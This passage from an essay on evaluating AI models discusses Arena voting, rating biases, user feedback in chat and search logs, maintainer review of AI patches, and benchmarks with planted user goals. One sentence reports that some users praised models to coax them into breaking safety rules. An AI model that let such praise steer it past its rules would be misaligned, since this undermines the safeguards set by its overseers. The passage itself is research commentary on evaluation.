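The largest collections of such choices come from public arenas. On Chatbot Arena, since renamed LMArena and then Arena, a visitor types a prompt and two anonymous models answer it side by side. The visitor chooses the better answer, calls a tie or says that both are bad, and only then learns the models' names. By June 2026, Arena (2026) reported more than 10 million monthly users, 700 million conversations and 82 million votes, or one vote for every eight or nine conversations. Some conversations involve no comparison,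 but many users must also have seen one and left without voting.

In an arena, the person who wrote the prompt usually casts the vote, so the vote is a first-party judgement, which most benchmarks lack. *compar:IA* (2026) reports that people write nearly all the prompts themselves on the French government's arena, with suggested prompts used in under 6% of queries. But at a conference arena described in *RSI Arena* (2026), visitors could draw a question from a bank of mostly real questions from other people's chats, and those who did voted as third-party graders.

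It is harder to know why people wrote their prompts. Many surely come from the "diverse, real-world use cases" that LMArena says its design reflects, but Arena's *Analysis of prompt freshness and benchmark contamination* also describes "tester" prompts, such as asking how many r's are in "strawberry", which people commonly try when a new model appears. Another 2.1% of prompts are some version of "hi". Arena removes duplicate greetings before it calculates its rankings, but a prompt can be newly worded and still be a test. A person who asks about "strawberry" presumably wants to see whether the model can count, not to learn the answer. The vote may record that intention perfectly well, but it is weak evidence of how the model would respond to someone who needs a cover letter.

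Itzhak and colleagues also surveyed 51 volunteers about informal testing, or "vibe-testing". Nearly all were technical people who used AI every day. Of those who answered, 82% had done such testing. When asked about their typical methods, 73.5% said they tried tasks from their own work, 44.9% said they gave deliberately vague instructions and 38.8% said they used a small set of personal test prompts.

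Someone who tries a new assistant on last month's cover letter knows which paragraph mattered and can judge the result by that, but someone who writes a vague instruction to see how the assistant copes may have no hidden goal for it to find. The survey counts people who have each of these habits, not prompts, and its respondents weren't a sample of arena voters, so it can't show what share of arena prompts are tests.

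Even when the need is real, the vote doesn't show what it was. When asked what mattered in judging an answer, 92% of survey respondents chose correctness, 59% clarity and 41% fit with their own workflow. Any of these could decide a vote, as could presentation. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) studied 137,293 decisive votes from the French arena. An increase of one standard deviation in bold text was associated with 11.0% higher odds of winning, and the same increase in vocabulary variety with 16.8% higher odds. Between otherwise evenly matched answers, this would raise the chance of winning from 50% to about 53% for bold text and 54% for vocabulary variety. These effects are small for a single vote, but adjusting for all measured presentation features moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places in the ranking.

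Zilinskas and colleagues do not claim that bold text causes people to vote for an answer, or that the adjusted ranking is more accurate. A voter is right to prefer bold headings when they make a long explanation easier to use, but the same headings would look odd in a cover letter. The vote is the same in both cases, so we would need to know the voter's goal to tell whether the formatting helped.

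Asking people while they are doing something else is one way to get fewer staged prompts. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a leaderboard that interrupts users' chats and offers them two anonymous answers to compare. One comes from the model they were already using, and they can decline before seeing either. This probably captures more real needs, but it still collects only a preference. Answers 2,000 tokens (word pieces) longer than their rivals won 67% of the time, and answers 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. After the vote, the chat continues from the winning answer, and the interface encourages the user to switch to the winning model.

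### Ratings and expectations

People also judge an answer against what they expected. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* tested this with 162 people, each of whom used one of six GPT or Claude models. They first saw a page introducing either that model or a stronger or weaker one from the same family, so a third of them expected too much and a third too little. With the model's help, they tried to match a picture, wrote a message applying for a sales job and made up funny acronyms.

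Before use, people who had seen an inflated description rated the model's intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, against 4.79 for those who had seen a deflated one, a difference of 0.66 standard deviations. On a five-point scale of usefulness and ease of use, the averages were 4.21 and 3.96, a difference of 0.43 standard deviations. After the tasks, both groups had moved towards each other, but the gap had not fully closed. The significance tests for the gap cover only the ratings from before use, so the evidence that it lasted is weaker.

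The researchers then looked for what predicted the change in each person's ratings. In the table, 0.47 means that a person one standard deviation higher on the predictor changed their rating by 0.47 standard deviations more.

| Predictor | Change in rated usefulness and ease | Change in rated intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the person's finished work | −0.01 | 0.11 |
| Whether the model met expectations | 0.47 | 0.50 |
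| Change in confidence about working with it | 0.47 | 0.36 |

Neither figure for quality differs significantly from zero. Ratings therefore changed with expectations, but the study detected no such relationship with measured performance.

This result calls for some caution. People reported both their expectations and their impressions, so a good mood might have raised both, whereas GPT-5 scored the quality of the work. Its scores matched human raters only weakly on two of the three tasks, and a noisy measure of quality will predict less than quality itself does. The scores weren't just noise, though, since they rose with the capability of the model people had actually used (a coefficient of 0.44), while the description had no detectable effect on them. The researchers also set the goals, so the study can't show whether people's ratings reflect getting what they privately wanted.

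The study suggests that two applicants with the same goal could rate the same cover letter differently because one had heard that the assistant was brilliant. Arenas avoid this problem by hiding the models' names, as long as voters can't recognise a model by its style. Ordinary products don't hide the name, so what users have heard about an assistant can still affect their ratings.

### Weeks later

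Interviewing the applicant after the letter has gone out can reveal the purpose behind the request. The applicant can say whether the employer asked about the gap, and the interviewer can ask follow-up questions until a vague complaint becomes specific. Interviews by Balepur and colleagues exposed nine flaws that their original measures had missed.

By then, the applicant knows more than when they made the request. If they got the job, they may remember having liked the letter all along. If they have learned that the employer accepts two pages, they may say they never really wanted it cut, when they have actually changed their mind because of what they learned. They may also have forgotten what they meant. And unlike an unprompted complaint the next morning, an interview answer is given only because someone asked, and people usually give a reason when asked for one.

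### Do people know their own reasons?

In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that the reasons people give for their judgements are often unreliable. In one experiment, passers-by in a shop compared four pairs of nylon stockings and chose the best. The pairs were identical, but about 40% of people chose the one on the far right and only 12% the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it had influenced them when asked. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often can't observe what causes their judgements, and instead offer a plausible explanation that an onlooker might also have given. An applicant who says that a letter's tone was too stiff may actually have disliked its layout.

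Nisbett and Wilson were writing about the causes of judgements, so their argument is less damaging to self-report than it may seem. They accepted that people know things about their own current evaluations and plans that observers don't. "I want to keep that paragraph" states a plan, and the applicant can know that plan better than an observer does and still be wrong about the reason for it.

Other psychologists disputed the broader conclusion. Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller replied in 1978 that researchers can see many of these influences only by comparing groups of people, so it is unfair to expect one participant to notice them. Two years later, Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued that people can report accurately on what they are attending to while they work, and that problems arise when researchers ask them afterwards to explain themselves. In 2014 Ben Newell and David Shanks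 questioned the stocking experiment itself. Position may have mattered only by affecting the order in which people inspected the stockings, in which case their denials were reasonable.

A later experiment cast doubt on whether people always keep track of the choice itself. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which was more attractive. In some trials they used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph and asked why the person had chosen it. Participants noticed no more than 26% of the swaps. Some defended the choice with details found only in the rejected face, such as earrings. The researchers called this *choice blindness* and found it again in a supermarket in 2010, where shoppers noticed no more than a third of the swaps between jams or teas they had just sampled.

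Skilled questioning seems to help. When Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the experiment with faces in 2013, an interviewer helped participants describe in detail how they had made some of their choices. With this help, participants detected 80% of the swaps. The method is slow, though, and a box marked "Why did you choose this answer?" doesn't provide that guidance.

Little depended on which of two strangers' faces or two similar jams people chose. An applicant who has worried for months about a three-year gap would probably notice if somebody said they wanted the opposite of what they had asked for. The findings are more relevant to weak preferences, such as which of two closing sentences sounds warmer, and many comparisons between good modern assistants depend on such preferences.

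### When there was no settled intention

Suppose the applicant had no view about the paragraph when they typed the request. They see a letter without it, feel that something is missing and tell a researcher that they wanted it kept. They are honestly reporting what they want now. But if the researcher records this as the intended meaning of the original request, the label describes an intention that didn't exist when the assistant did the work.

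The same applicant might have been equally content with a different letter. If the paragraph had been reduced to a sentence, they might have said that was exactly right. The "intended reading" would then depend on which letter they were shown. A benchmark that stored their answer to the first letter would mark the second one wrong, although they would have accepted it. The earlier calculation of a labeller's best possible accuracy doesn't cover this case, because it assumed that every requester already had a goal.

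The record can also shape what people want later. In a 2014 study, Johansson, Hall and colleagues found that people who had accepted a swapped face as their own choice became more likely to choose it when they saw the pair again. People's criteria can also change without any trickery. For *Who Validates the Validators?*, published in 2024, Shreya Shankar and colleagues watched nine practitioners set up automatic graders for language models' outputs. The practitioners needed criteria to start grading, but they changed those criteria as they graded, and some criteria depended on the particular outputs they had seen. The researchers called this *criteria drift*.

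A test author can reduce the problem by asking before anyone sees an output and by offering "I don't mind" and "I hadn't thought about it" as answers. Either answer would show that the test should accept both treatments of the paragraph. An early question can also create a wish. To check for this, the author could ask a random half of requesters beforehand and everyone afterwards. If the two halves then gave different answers on average, the early question had influenced some requesters, but the comparison couldn't show which ones.

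A wish that forms late still matters to a company that wants satisfied customers. It just can't show whether the assistant understood the request.

### What can a later test reuse?

A rating records one person's opinion of one output. If 100 applicants each rate letters from five systems, the test author has 500 ratings, none of which covers a sixth system. Testing the sixth requires 100 more ratings from the same people, who by then have seen five versions of their own letter and may have found a job. Votes have the same limit, since knowing that an applicant preferred letter A to letter B doesn't reveal what they would think of letter C. Arenas can estimate how often one model beats another across all prompts, but not which letter a particular applicant would choose.

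Standards also change. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) examined 1.26 million Chatbot Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024 in which neither model had changed. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, a fast rise for a share that averaged 17.1% over the period. It also rose among returning voters, tracked by network address, so a change in who was voting doesn't explain it. The data didn't include the prompts themselves, so harder prompts could account for part of the rise, although it persisted after controlling for difficulty, language and content.

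Relative judgements were steadier, and in 2024 the stronger model's share of decisive votes showed no trend. The shift in standards was similar across models, so Chen and colleagues could estimate it from other pairs and remove most of it, reducing the average rise from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. An arena can therefore keep old ratings usable by continuing to collect votes on a few unchanged models. This corrects averages but can't predict what one applicant would say about a new letter.

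A stated goal stays useful longer than a rating. If the applicant writes, "One page, readable type, and keep the explanation of my three years out of work", a test author can apply those conditions to letters from any future system without contacting the applicant again. This is the strongest practical reason to ask for the goal as well as the rating.

Someone still has to interpret the conditions. A system might cut the explanation from four sentences to two, or move it into the opening paragraph, and the applicant never said whether either would count as keeping it. People also can't list conditions for faults they haven't imagined. A future letter could satisfy all three conditions and still apologise for the gap so abjectly that the applicant would never send it. Whoever applies the conditions is again a third-party grader, but has much less to guess than someone with only the original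 request. To find out how much guessing remains, the test author would have to show the applicant some of the new letters and compare the applicant's verdicts with the grader's.

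## What does the user's behaviour after the answer reveal?

Even if the applicant never answers a question about the letter, they will still do something with it. They might type "No, I meant keep the part about my gap", rephrase the request, paste the missing paragraph back in, or close the window. Recording these actions doesn't require interrupting the applicant or asking a question that could suggest a preference to them. But most of them have more than one explanation.

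| What the user does | What it suggests | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Corrects the assistant | The answer missed something the user already wanted | Seeing the answer gave the user a new idea |
| Rephrases the request | The assistant misunderstood | The user changed their mind, or is moving on to the next step |
| Edits the output | The changed part was wrong | The user learned something new, or took a friend's advice |
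| Keeps suggested code | The code does what the user wanted | The user hasn't tested it, or plans to rewrite it |
| Deletes suggested code | The code was wrong | The user's plan changed |
| Merges a patch | The patch does what the project needed | The reviewer overlooked a fault |
| Rejects a patch | The patch doesn't solve the problem | It solves the problem but breaks the project's conventions |
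| Says nothing more | The answer was fine | The user gave up, or hasn't noticed the error |

### Clicks and repeated searches

Researchers first used behaviour this way in web search, where a click on a result seems to show that the user prefers it. Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005), in *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, tested how far clicks can be trusted as a sign of preference. They tracked the eye movements of Cornell students who used Google to answer ten set questions, such as where to find the homepage of the statistician Michael Jordan. In a later phase with 22 students, they swapped the top two results for some and reversed the order of the whole page for others, and none of the students suspected anything.

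The students looked at the top two results about equally often but clicked the first far more. Separate judges rated how promising each result looked. A longer article on the same experiments, *Evaluating the Accuracy of Implicit Feedback from Clicks and Query Reformulations* (Joachims, Granka and colleagues, 2007), compares those ratings with clicks on the normal and swapped pages. Students who clicked only one of the two results chose the first 34 times out of 36 when the judges preferred it, but chose the second only 9 times out of 24 when the judges preferred that one. The researchers called this preference for the first result *trust bias*, since the students seemed to rely on Google to put the best result first.

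Clicks also depended on the alternatives. On reversed pages, students clicked results that the judges had ranked lower (an average rank of 2.45, with 1 being best, against 2.10 on normal pages). A click therefore suggests that the result was the best of those the student looked at, though it may still be poor.

To correct for both effects, Joachims and colleagues compared each clicked result with the results above it that the student had skipped. In the first phase, these comparisons matched the judges' preferences 80.8% of the time, while two judges agreed with each other 89.5% of the time. Radlinski and Joachims instead randomized part of the presentation so that position would not favour either result, as described in *Minimally Invasive Randomization for Collecting Unbiased Preferences from Clickthrough Logs* (2006). Neither method helps much with an assistant that returns a single letter,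 because the applicant has no other letter to skip. Trust bias probably still applies, since an applicant who trusts the assistant may send the letter without reading it closely.

Rewritten searches gave better evidence than single clicks. Students clicked nothing after about 40% of the queries in the later phase. When they then rewrote the query and clicked a result, the judges preferred that page to the top result of the abandoned search 85% of the time. But the researchers had set the question, so they knew both queries served it. Anyone reading an ordinary log has to guess whether two queries share a goal. The judges were also outsiders, so none of these figures measures how well clicks reveal a goal only the searcher knows.

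A rewritten query can wrongly suggest that the answer didn't give the user what they wanted. *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments* (2026) describes a person who searched for "Conference poster layout", spent 42.6 seconds on the AI-written overview, and then searched for "Two-column poster, color scheme". On the feedback form, the searcher ticked "Too Verbose" but not "Not What I Wanted". The new query may have been the next step in making the poster.

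Outsiders also find it hard to interpret a user's whole search history. In *Identifying Re-finding Difficulty from User Query Logs*, by Sadeghi, Blanco and colleagues, twelve assessors judged whether people were struggling to find a page they had visited before. Pairs of assessors agreed 51% of the time with brief guidelines and no practice, and 79% with detailed guidelines and practice. Agreement corrected for chance (Cohen's kappa) averaged only 0.2 across the study's four conditions. Nobody asked the searchers whether they had struggled.

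### Complaints and thanks in chatbot logs

A chatbot user can say what was wrong, which a click can't. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, looked for unprompted feedback in logs from Chatbot Arena. One of them read 223 conversations and found 101 cases in 77 of them:

- In 37 cases, the user repeated or rephrased the request.
- In 24, the user asked for a clarification that the answer should have included.
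- In 18, the user pointed out an error and said how to fix it ("No, I wanted...").
- In 13, the user said only that the answer was wrong.
- In 9, the user praised or thanked the model.

Only the 18 corrections reliably show what the user wanted instead. It makes sense that few users gave thanks, because thanks, unlike a correction, can't get them a better answer.

Other counts vary widely. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, applied the same categories to 34 random conversations from WildChat, a collection of logs that people shared in exchange for free access to ChatGPT. In 30 of the 34, the user's second message contained feedback. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *WildFeedback*, had GPT-4 check 148,715 conversations from the same collection for 18 signs of satisfaction or dissatisfaction, and found them in about 12.8%.

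The small sample can't explain a gap this large. Different definitions probably explain some of it, and automatic detectors also miss a lot. When Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini look for feedback in whole conversations, it found 36% of what human readers had marked. An older model used by Don-Yehiya and colleagues was right about 58 of the 134 passages it flagged in their hand-checked conversations. They then used it to extract 173,859 examples from a much larger set, and more than half of those would be mistakes at the same accuracy.

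Many of the mistakes are debatable. One user told a model, "I am interested to know how you work", received a general description, and asked, "Can I make you on my own computer?" The detector classified this as a request for clarification, while the human reader considered it a new question. *Conv-to-Bench* (2026), which builds coding tests from conversations, has instructions that count a request for clarification as negative if it suggests that the previous answer failed, so whoever applies them also has to decide why the user asked.

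Users' words carry some information about dissatisfaction, but a program that reads them will still misclassify many users. In *Beyond Fluent Responses*, Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026) trained programs to detect self-reported dissatisfaction from what users wrote. On a measure that combines precision and recall, random guessing would score about 17.8%, the share of dissatisfied cases, and a perfect detector would score 100%. The best program for English scored up to 15 percentage points above random guessing.

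### Does feedback predict quality?

Praise can be a poor guide to the quality of an answer. Liu and colleagues found that prompts followed by praise in the Chatbot Arena logs were of lower quality than randomly chosen prompts. Many came from people trying to get a model to break its safety rules, who praised it to encourage it to continue. In WildChat, prompts followed by praise were better than average. The praise probably reflected what these users wanted in both logs, but a company that trained a model to earn praise would get very different results depending on which log it used.

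Complaints should be more useful because they often name a fault. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini answer requests that had drawn complaints, once with the complaint and once without it. A separate scoring program rated the answer written with the complaint higher only 19% of the time when given just the original request, and 48% of the time when also given the complaint. The answers hadn't changed, but the scorer had more evidence of what the user wanted.

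Training on the improved answers also had mixed results. Compared with training on answers written without the complaints, it raised scores in three of four comparisons on a test of short questions but lowered them in all four on a test of longer, more detailed requests. Liu and colleagues suggest that a model trained to guess at unstated wishes may follow clear instructions less closely.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that the usual graders undervalue feedback. They had two models revise answers that real users had complained about. The larger model fixed the problem 89% of the time with the feedback and 70% without it, while the smaller one did so 53% and 26% of the time. A strong LLM judge, shown the original request but not the complaint, then compared the two revisions in cases where only the one made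 with feedback had fixed the problem. It chose the corrected answer in 34% of the larger model's cases and 54% of the smaller one's.

These percentages are uncertain because a language model also decided whether each revision had fixed the complaint. On a sample of real conversations, its decisions agreed only weakly with human ones (a kappa of 0.24). In an artificial version of the test, where the researchers had planted the errors, kappa was 0.81. Even there, the judge chose the corrected answer in only 54.6% of the larger model's cases, compared with 80.9% of the smaller model's.

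The study also left out most complaints about personal wishes, because a model first removed feedback that would not apply to everyone who asked the same question. Only 47.9% of the feedback remained. Don-Yehiya and colleagues give the example of someone who asks for a pasta recipe and later says that it should be vegan. Hidden goals consist of this kind of information, but the later request doesn't show whether the user had it in mind when they first asked. They may have been vegan for years, or may have just remembered that a vegan friend was coming to dinner.

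### Edits, accepted code and silence

An edit can be more specific than a complaint because it shows what the user removed and what they put in its place. But it doesn't show that they approved of the rest. People leave weak sentences alone when they are in a hurry, and an applicant who changes only the date may not have read anything else.

Code assistants record whether a programmer accepts a suggestion and whether the code is still there later. In 2022, Albert Ziegler and colleagues at GitHub found that acceptance was a better predictor of how productive programmers said they felt than survival was. A programmer may find a suggestion useful as a starting point and rewrite all of it an hour later. Programmers may also feel productive without getting code that does what they wanted.

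Most users leave no comment, and their silence is the hardest behaviour to interpret. Don-Yehiya and colleagues compared the recent logs with 100 conversations from a 2019 chatbot. Annotators had marked 48 errors, but users had given feedback only 11 times, so most of the errors seem to have passed without comment. Those users may have stayed quiet because they expected little from the chatbot. An applicant who expects a great deal could be just as quiet, either because they trust the letter or because fixing it themselves is quicker than explaining what is wrong.

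### Patches that passed the tests

Rejecting a patch is more deliberate than leaving a chat, because someone has read the code and decided not to add it to the project. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, asked four active maintainers of three open-source projects to review 296 patches written by AI. The patches addressed 95 problems from SWE-bench Verified, whose automatic tests also have faults. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a machine had written each patch, and could accept it or request changes.

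The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided the acceptance rates for AI patches by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. After this adjustment, the models still scored about 24 percentage points lower under maintainers' review than under the automatic tests. Roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged. The models ranged from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, so current ones may do better.

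Maintainers gave three main reasons for requesting changes: the patch didn't fix the problem, it broke other code, or its quality was poor. The person who reported a bug would care about the first and probably the second. The third often concerns the project's conventions, which a user who only wants a working program may not know.

A maintainer is thus only partly a requester. Maintainers decide what the project needs and have to maintain the code, so their wish for readable code is part of a patch's purpose. But the person who opened the issue may have wanted something narrower, and the maintainers in this study hadn't necessarily written any of the issues. METR also paid them to make hypothetical decisions about old problems, without the automatic checks they would normally run. Their verdicts are better evidence of what the projects would accept than of what the issue reporters meant.

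The 68% figure suggests that even what a project will accept isn't fixed. Maintainers requested changes to about a third of the patches their own projects had once accepted, although on average they rated the human patches as 90% of the way to being mergeable. Standards may have changed, or a different maintainer may have made the original decision. A request for changes also often starts a discussion, and human developers usually get to revise their work. The AI systems had only one attempt, so some of their rejected patches might have been accepted after one comment and a revision.

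### The applicant restores the paragraph

Suppose the assistant returns a one-page letter without the paragraph on the employment gap, and the applicant pastes that paragraph back in before sending it. The applicant almost certainly didn't want to send a letter that left out the gap. But the edit doesn't show whether they already wanted the paragraph when they typed the request, or decided only after seeing the letter without it or talking to a friend. They might also have been happy with one sentence, but found it quicker to paste in the old text than to write a new one.

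The applicant's other edits can help show what they wanted. If they cut two lines about a summer job to make room, they still wanted one page and cared more about the gap than the job. If they let the letter run onto a second page, either the paragraph mattered more to them than the limit or they had learned there was no limit.

To see how much we can infer from the trace, take 100 applicants with the invented goals used earlier. Suppose 60% of those who wanted the whole paragraph put it back, along with 20% of those who wanted a sentence. Of those who wanted no mention, 10% change their minds and put it back too. Everyone else sends the letter as they received it.

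| What the applicant wanted at first | Restored the paragraph | Sent the letter as it came |
|---|---|---|
| The whole paragraph | 30 | 20 |
| One sentence | 4 | 16 |
| No mention of the gap | 3 | 27 |
| Total | 37 | 63 |

A labeller who sees that the applicant restored the paragraph and writes "keep it whole" is right about 30 of 37 applicants, or 81%. When the applicant changes nothing, the best guess is "leave it out", which is right for only 27 of 63, or 43%. The other 36 sent a letter that lacked something they had wanted, so a company that counted their silence as success would be wrong about all of them. Across all 100 applicants, seeing the traces raises the labeller's accuracy from 50% to 57%.

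Even a clear trace is a reaction to one letter, so it has the same reuse problem as a rating. If the applicant restores a paragraph that the first assistant left out, that doesn't show whether they would have lengthened one that a second assistant had shortened. A test author could compare the second assistant's letter with the version the applicant sent, but that version contains much of the first assistant's wording, and a better letter might share little of that wording.

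The author could instead turn the edit into a rule, such as "the letter must explain the gap". Similarly, Shi and colleagues had GPT-4 summarise users' feedback as checklists for judging new answers. With the checklists, GPT-4 more often favoured answers written to suit the user. But those answers were written from the same summaries, so a mistake in a summary would have skewed both the answers and the judgements in the same way.

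Replaying the conversation with a new assistant doesn't work either. If the new assistant's letter includes the paragraph, the applicant's next recorded message, "Where has the bit about my gap gone?", no longer makes sense. The log doesn't contain what the applicant would have typed instead.

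## What is gained and lost when the test's author sets the user's goal?

A log can't show how the applicant would have replied to a different assistant, so a test can instead use someone who plays the applicant and can reply to any assistant. The player has to know what the applicant wants, so the test's author first writes down a goal, called a *planted goal*. A language model that plays the applicant is called a *simulated user*. The author knows the hidden goal exactly because they made it up.

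### Inventing an applicant

For the cover letter, an author could build the test like this:

1. Write the full goal, which is one page in readable type with the paragraph about the three-year gap kept whole.
2. Write an opening request that leaves part of it out, such as "Cut this cover letter to one page."
3. Give the full goal to a simulated user or a hired person, with instructions to reveal the missing part only if the assistant asks about it.
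4. Let the assistant read the request, ask whatever it likes and produce a letter.
5. Score the letter against the full goal, including the part that the request left out.

When the test's author sets the user's goal, the author can write two test items in which applicants send the same letter and sentence but want opposite things. An assistant can tell the applicants apart by asking what they want. Another laboratory can rerun both items years later, because an invented applicant's goal and circumstances stay the same.

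The best-known test of this kind is tau-bench, which Shunyu Yao and colleagues released in 2024. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) describes it as having 115 tasks set in an online shop and 50 set at an airline. Tau-bench tests an *agent*, a language model that can act through software tools, on looking up and changing customers' records while following company policy. The simulated customer has a written instruction that the agent never sees. In one task, a customer called Yusuf Rossi wants to exchange a keyboard for a similar one with clicky switches, and a thermostat for one that works with Google Home. If the shop has no clicky keyboard that is also full-size and backlit, he would rather exchange only the thermostat. An agent that never learns of this condition may order him a keyboard he doesn't want.

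When the conversation ends, a program compares the shop's database with the final state the author specified. It also searches the agent's messages for any facts the customer needed, such as a refund amount. The agent's manner does not affect the score. A check like this would catch the unchanged T-shirt order that satisfied the raters in the *GAUGE* study.

The comparison works only if each task has a single correct final database, so authors have to settle every choice in advance. One customer wants a shorter bamboo skateboard and will take the most expensive one available "because you believe price is quality". Another has $1,131 left on a card and an order that costs more, so the instruction ranks four remedies, from splitting the payment to cancelling the whole order. Real shoppers may have no such rule or ranking until they see the options.

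### Doing what was asked and missing the goal

Sikes and Sreedharan (2026), in *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, state the problem formally. They describe a situation by the set of facts that are true in it. Each action requires certain facts, then adds some and deletes others. Let *I* be the starting situation, π a sequence of actions, and *T*(π, *I*) the set of facts that hold once the system has carried them out. Let *S* be the facts that the person asked for and *G* the facts that the person wants. On a definition that Sikes and Sreedharan take from earlier work, the stated goal is misaligned with the true one if some sequence π exists for which

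*T*(π, *I*) ⊇ *S*, but *T*(π, *I*) ⊉ *G*.

The symbol ⊇ means "includes every fact in". In their example, a customer asks a bank's chatbot to pay the rent, expecting it to schedule a credit-card payment for the end of the month. The chatbot instead pays immediately from the customer's current account, emptying it and triggering overdraft fees. The rent is paid, so the result includes everything in *S*, but *G* also included paying by credit card at the end of the month. Deleting the paragraph about the gap follows the same pattern, because the letter then fits on one page but lacks something the applicant wanted.

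The definition requires only that a bad plan exists, so it describes the request, not the system, which might by luck choose a plan that satisfies both goals. Most everyday requests would count as misaligned, because people rarely list everything they want.

Sikes and Sreedharan tested how well language models could recover missing goal facts in 500 planning puzzles, such as stacking blocks. Each puzzle had two to six goal facts, and the researchers hid at least one from the model. They also gave the imagined human false beliefs about the starting situation. The model saw the true situation, the human's mistaken version of it, and the plan the human expected the system to follow, so it had plenty of clues. Its answer counted as correct only if it named every goal fact and no others.

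No model asked a question unless the researchers told it to. In a second experiment, they told the models to ask questions, and another language model with the full list of goals answered. The table shows how often two of the models recovered the whole goal, with the same wording in the final prompt. Each percentage covers 61 to 100 completed puzzles.

| Type of puzzle | Gemma, no questions | Gemma, with answers | Qwen, no questions | Qwen, with answers |
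|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 13% | 42% | 19% | 27% |
| Childsnack | 20% | 18% | 24% | 13% |
| Driverlog | 31% | 32% | 39% | 31% |
| Rovers | 22% | 21% | 52% | 37% |
| Satellite | 4% | 8% | 12% | 11% |

Asking helped Gemma a great deal with Blocksworld and made little difference elsewhere. Qwen did worse in four of the five types when it asked, probably in part because the answers led it to add goals that nobody had. It added such goals in 36% of its final responses after asking, compared with 11% when it had asked nothing.

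The simulated human was also unreliable. It often listed all the goals, leaving the other model nothing to infer. Sometimes it replied that there were no goals beyond those already listed, even though the other model couldn't see the list. Setting the goal in advance makes the right answer certain, but a simulated user can still misreport it.

### Did the request leave out anything that mattered?

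A system deserves credit for uncovering a hidden goal only if it couldn't have succeeded without doing so. *Dialogue-SWEBench* (King and Flanigan, 2026) turns the 500 coding problems of SWE-bench Verified into conversations. For each problem, a language model paraphrased the title of the original issue as an opening request and removed any details that would let an agent avoid talking to the user. The researchers reviewed every request by hand. The simulated user knows the full text of the issue but not the solution or the tests, and the agent can send it messages while working on the code. To check whether agents could succeed without uncovering the goal, the researchers silenced the user.

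King and Flanigan also ran 50 of the problems in a version where every message to the user got the reply that the user was unavailable.

| Model | Solved with the user's replies | Solved from the opening request alone |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 68% | 40% |
| GPT-5 | 58% | 44% |
| Devstral 2 Small | 42% | 32% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 38% | 26% |

All four models did worse without the replies, so the replies evidently contained information the agents needed and used. The sizes of the drops are less certain, since Devstral's ten-point drop amounts to only five problems. The agents also solved between 26% and 44% of the problems without any replies. In those cases, the opening request may have been enough, or the agent may have worked out the rest from the code. The agent may also have remembered the project's real fix from training, as OpenAI found with this same set of problems.

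The simulated user knows only the issue, but the score comes from the developers' tests. In the pylint case, the tests require a function name that the user doesn't know, so asking the user questions would not reveal it. A planted goal removes doubt about the label only if scoring is based on the same goal that the user was given.

*iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) keeps closer control of what the agent can find out and where. Its agents operate the simulated iPhone of an invented person, Jordan Avery, and can read a history of 3,051 actions Jordan has taken on it. In each of 130 tasks, the request leaves out some details, and the researchers mark each missing detail as either *inferable* from the history or *ask-only*. If Jordan says "book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow", past reservations identify the restaurant, but only Jordan can supply the time and the number of guests.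 Where they could, the researchers chose ask-only values that differ from the app's defaults, so that an agent that leaves the defaults unchanged is unlikely to pass.

Recall is the share of details available only by asking the user that the agent asked about, and precision is the share of its questions that obtained a new detail of this kind. Claude Opus 5, the best of seven agents, completed 91.6% of the required actions but got everything right in only 47.7% of tasks. Its recall was 44%, and the lowest among the seven was 11%. Ning and colleagues read failed attempts by two of the agents and found that an agent sometimes noticed a missing detail but guessed instead of asking. At other times it didn't notice, as when one booked a round trip on the dates the app had already filled in.

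Telling agents to look for gaps and ask about them before starting had a large effect. Claude Sonnet 5's recall rose from 26% to 85%, and its rate of complete success from 39% to 54%. Its precision fell from 60% to 43%, so it asked Jordan many more unnecessary questions.

The researchers decide which questions count as needless. An agent that asks "The usual place?" loses precision, because the answer is already in the history. Where the history gave weak or mixed evidence for a preference, Ning and colleagues revised it until it supported a clear one. Real histories stay mixed, and someone who goes to the same restaurant nine times out of ten may be glad to be asked before the tenth dinner. An inferable detail is an interpretation of Jordan's history, and it always matches what Jordan intended because the researchers made sure it would.

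### Giving the script to people

If simulated users behave like people, an agent should succeed about as often with either. Seshadri and colleagues tested this on 18 of tau-bench's shopping tasks. They ran every shopping task five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer, then chose three tasks at each possible number of successes, from zero to five, so the simulated success rate on the chosen tasks was 50%. They then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, with about 40 in most groups. Each person played the customer in four tasks with the same agent.

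The agent succeeded 45.2% of the time with American participants, which is close to 50%, but its results with people and with the simulated customer differed more on some groups of tasks. On tasks where it had always failed with the simulated customer, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. On tasks where it had succeeded in three out of five simulated runs, it succeeded only 39.0% of the time with people.

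Part of the improvement on the hardest tasks probably comes from how the researchers chose them. An agent that succeeds at a task one time in five will fail all five runs about a third of the time, so some of these tasks were likely easier than they looked. The same effect can't easily explain the fall from 60% to 39%, because chance would pull the figure only towards the average of about 50%. There were only three tasks at each level, though.

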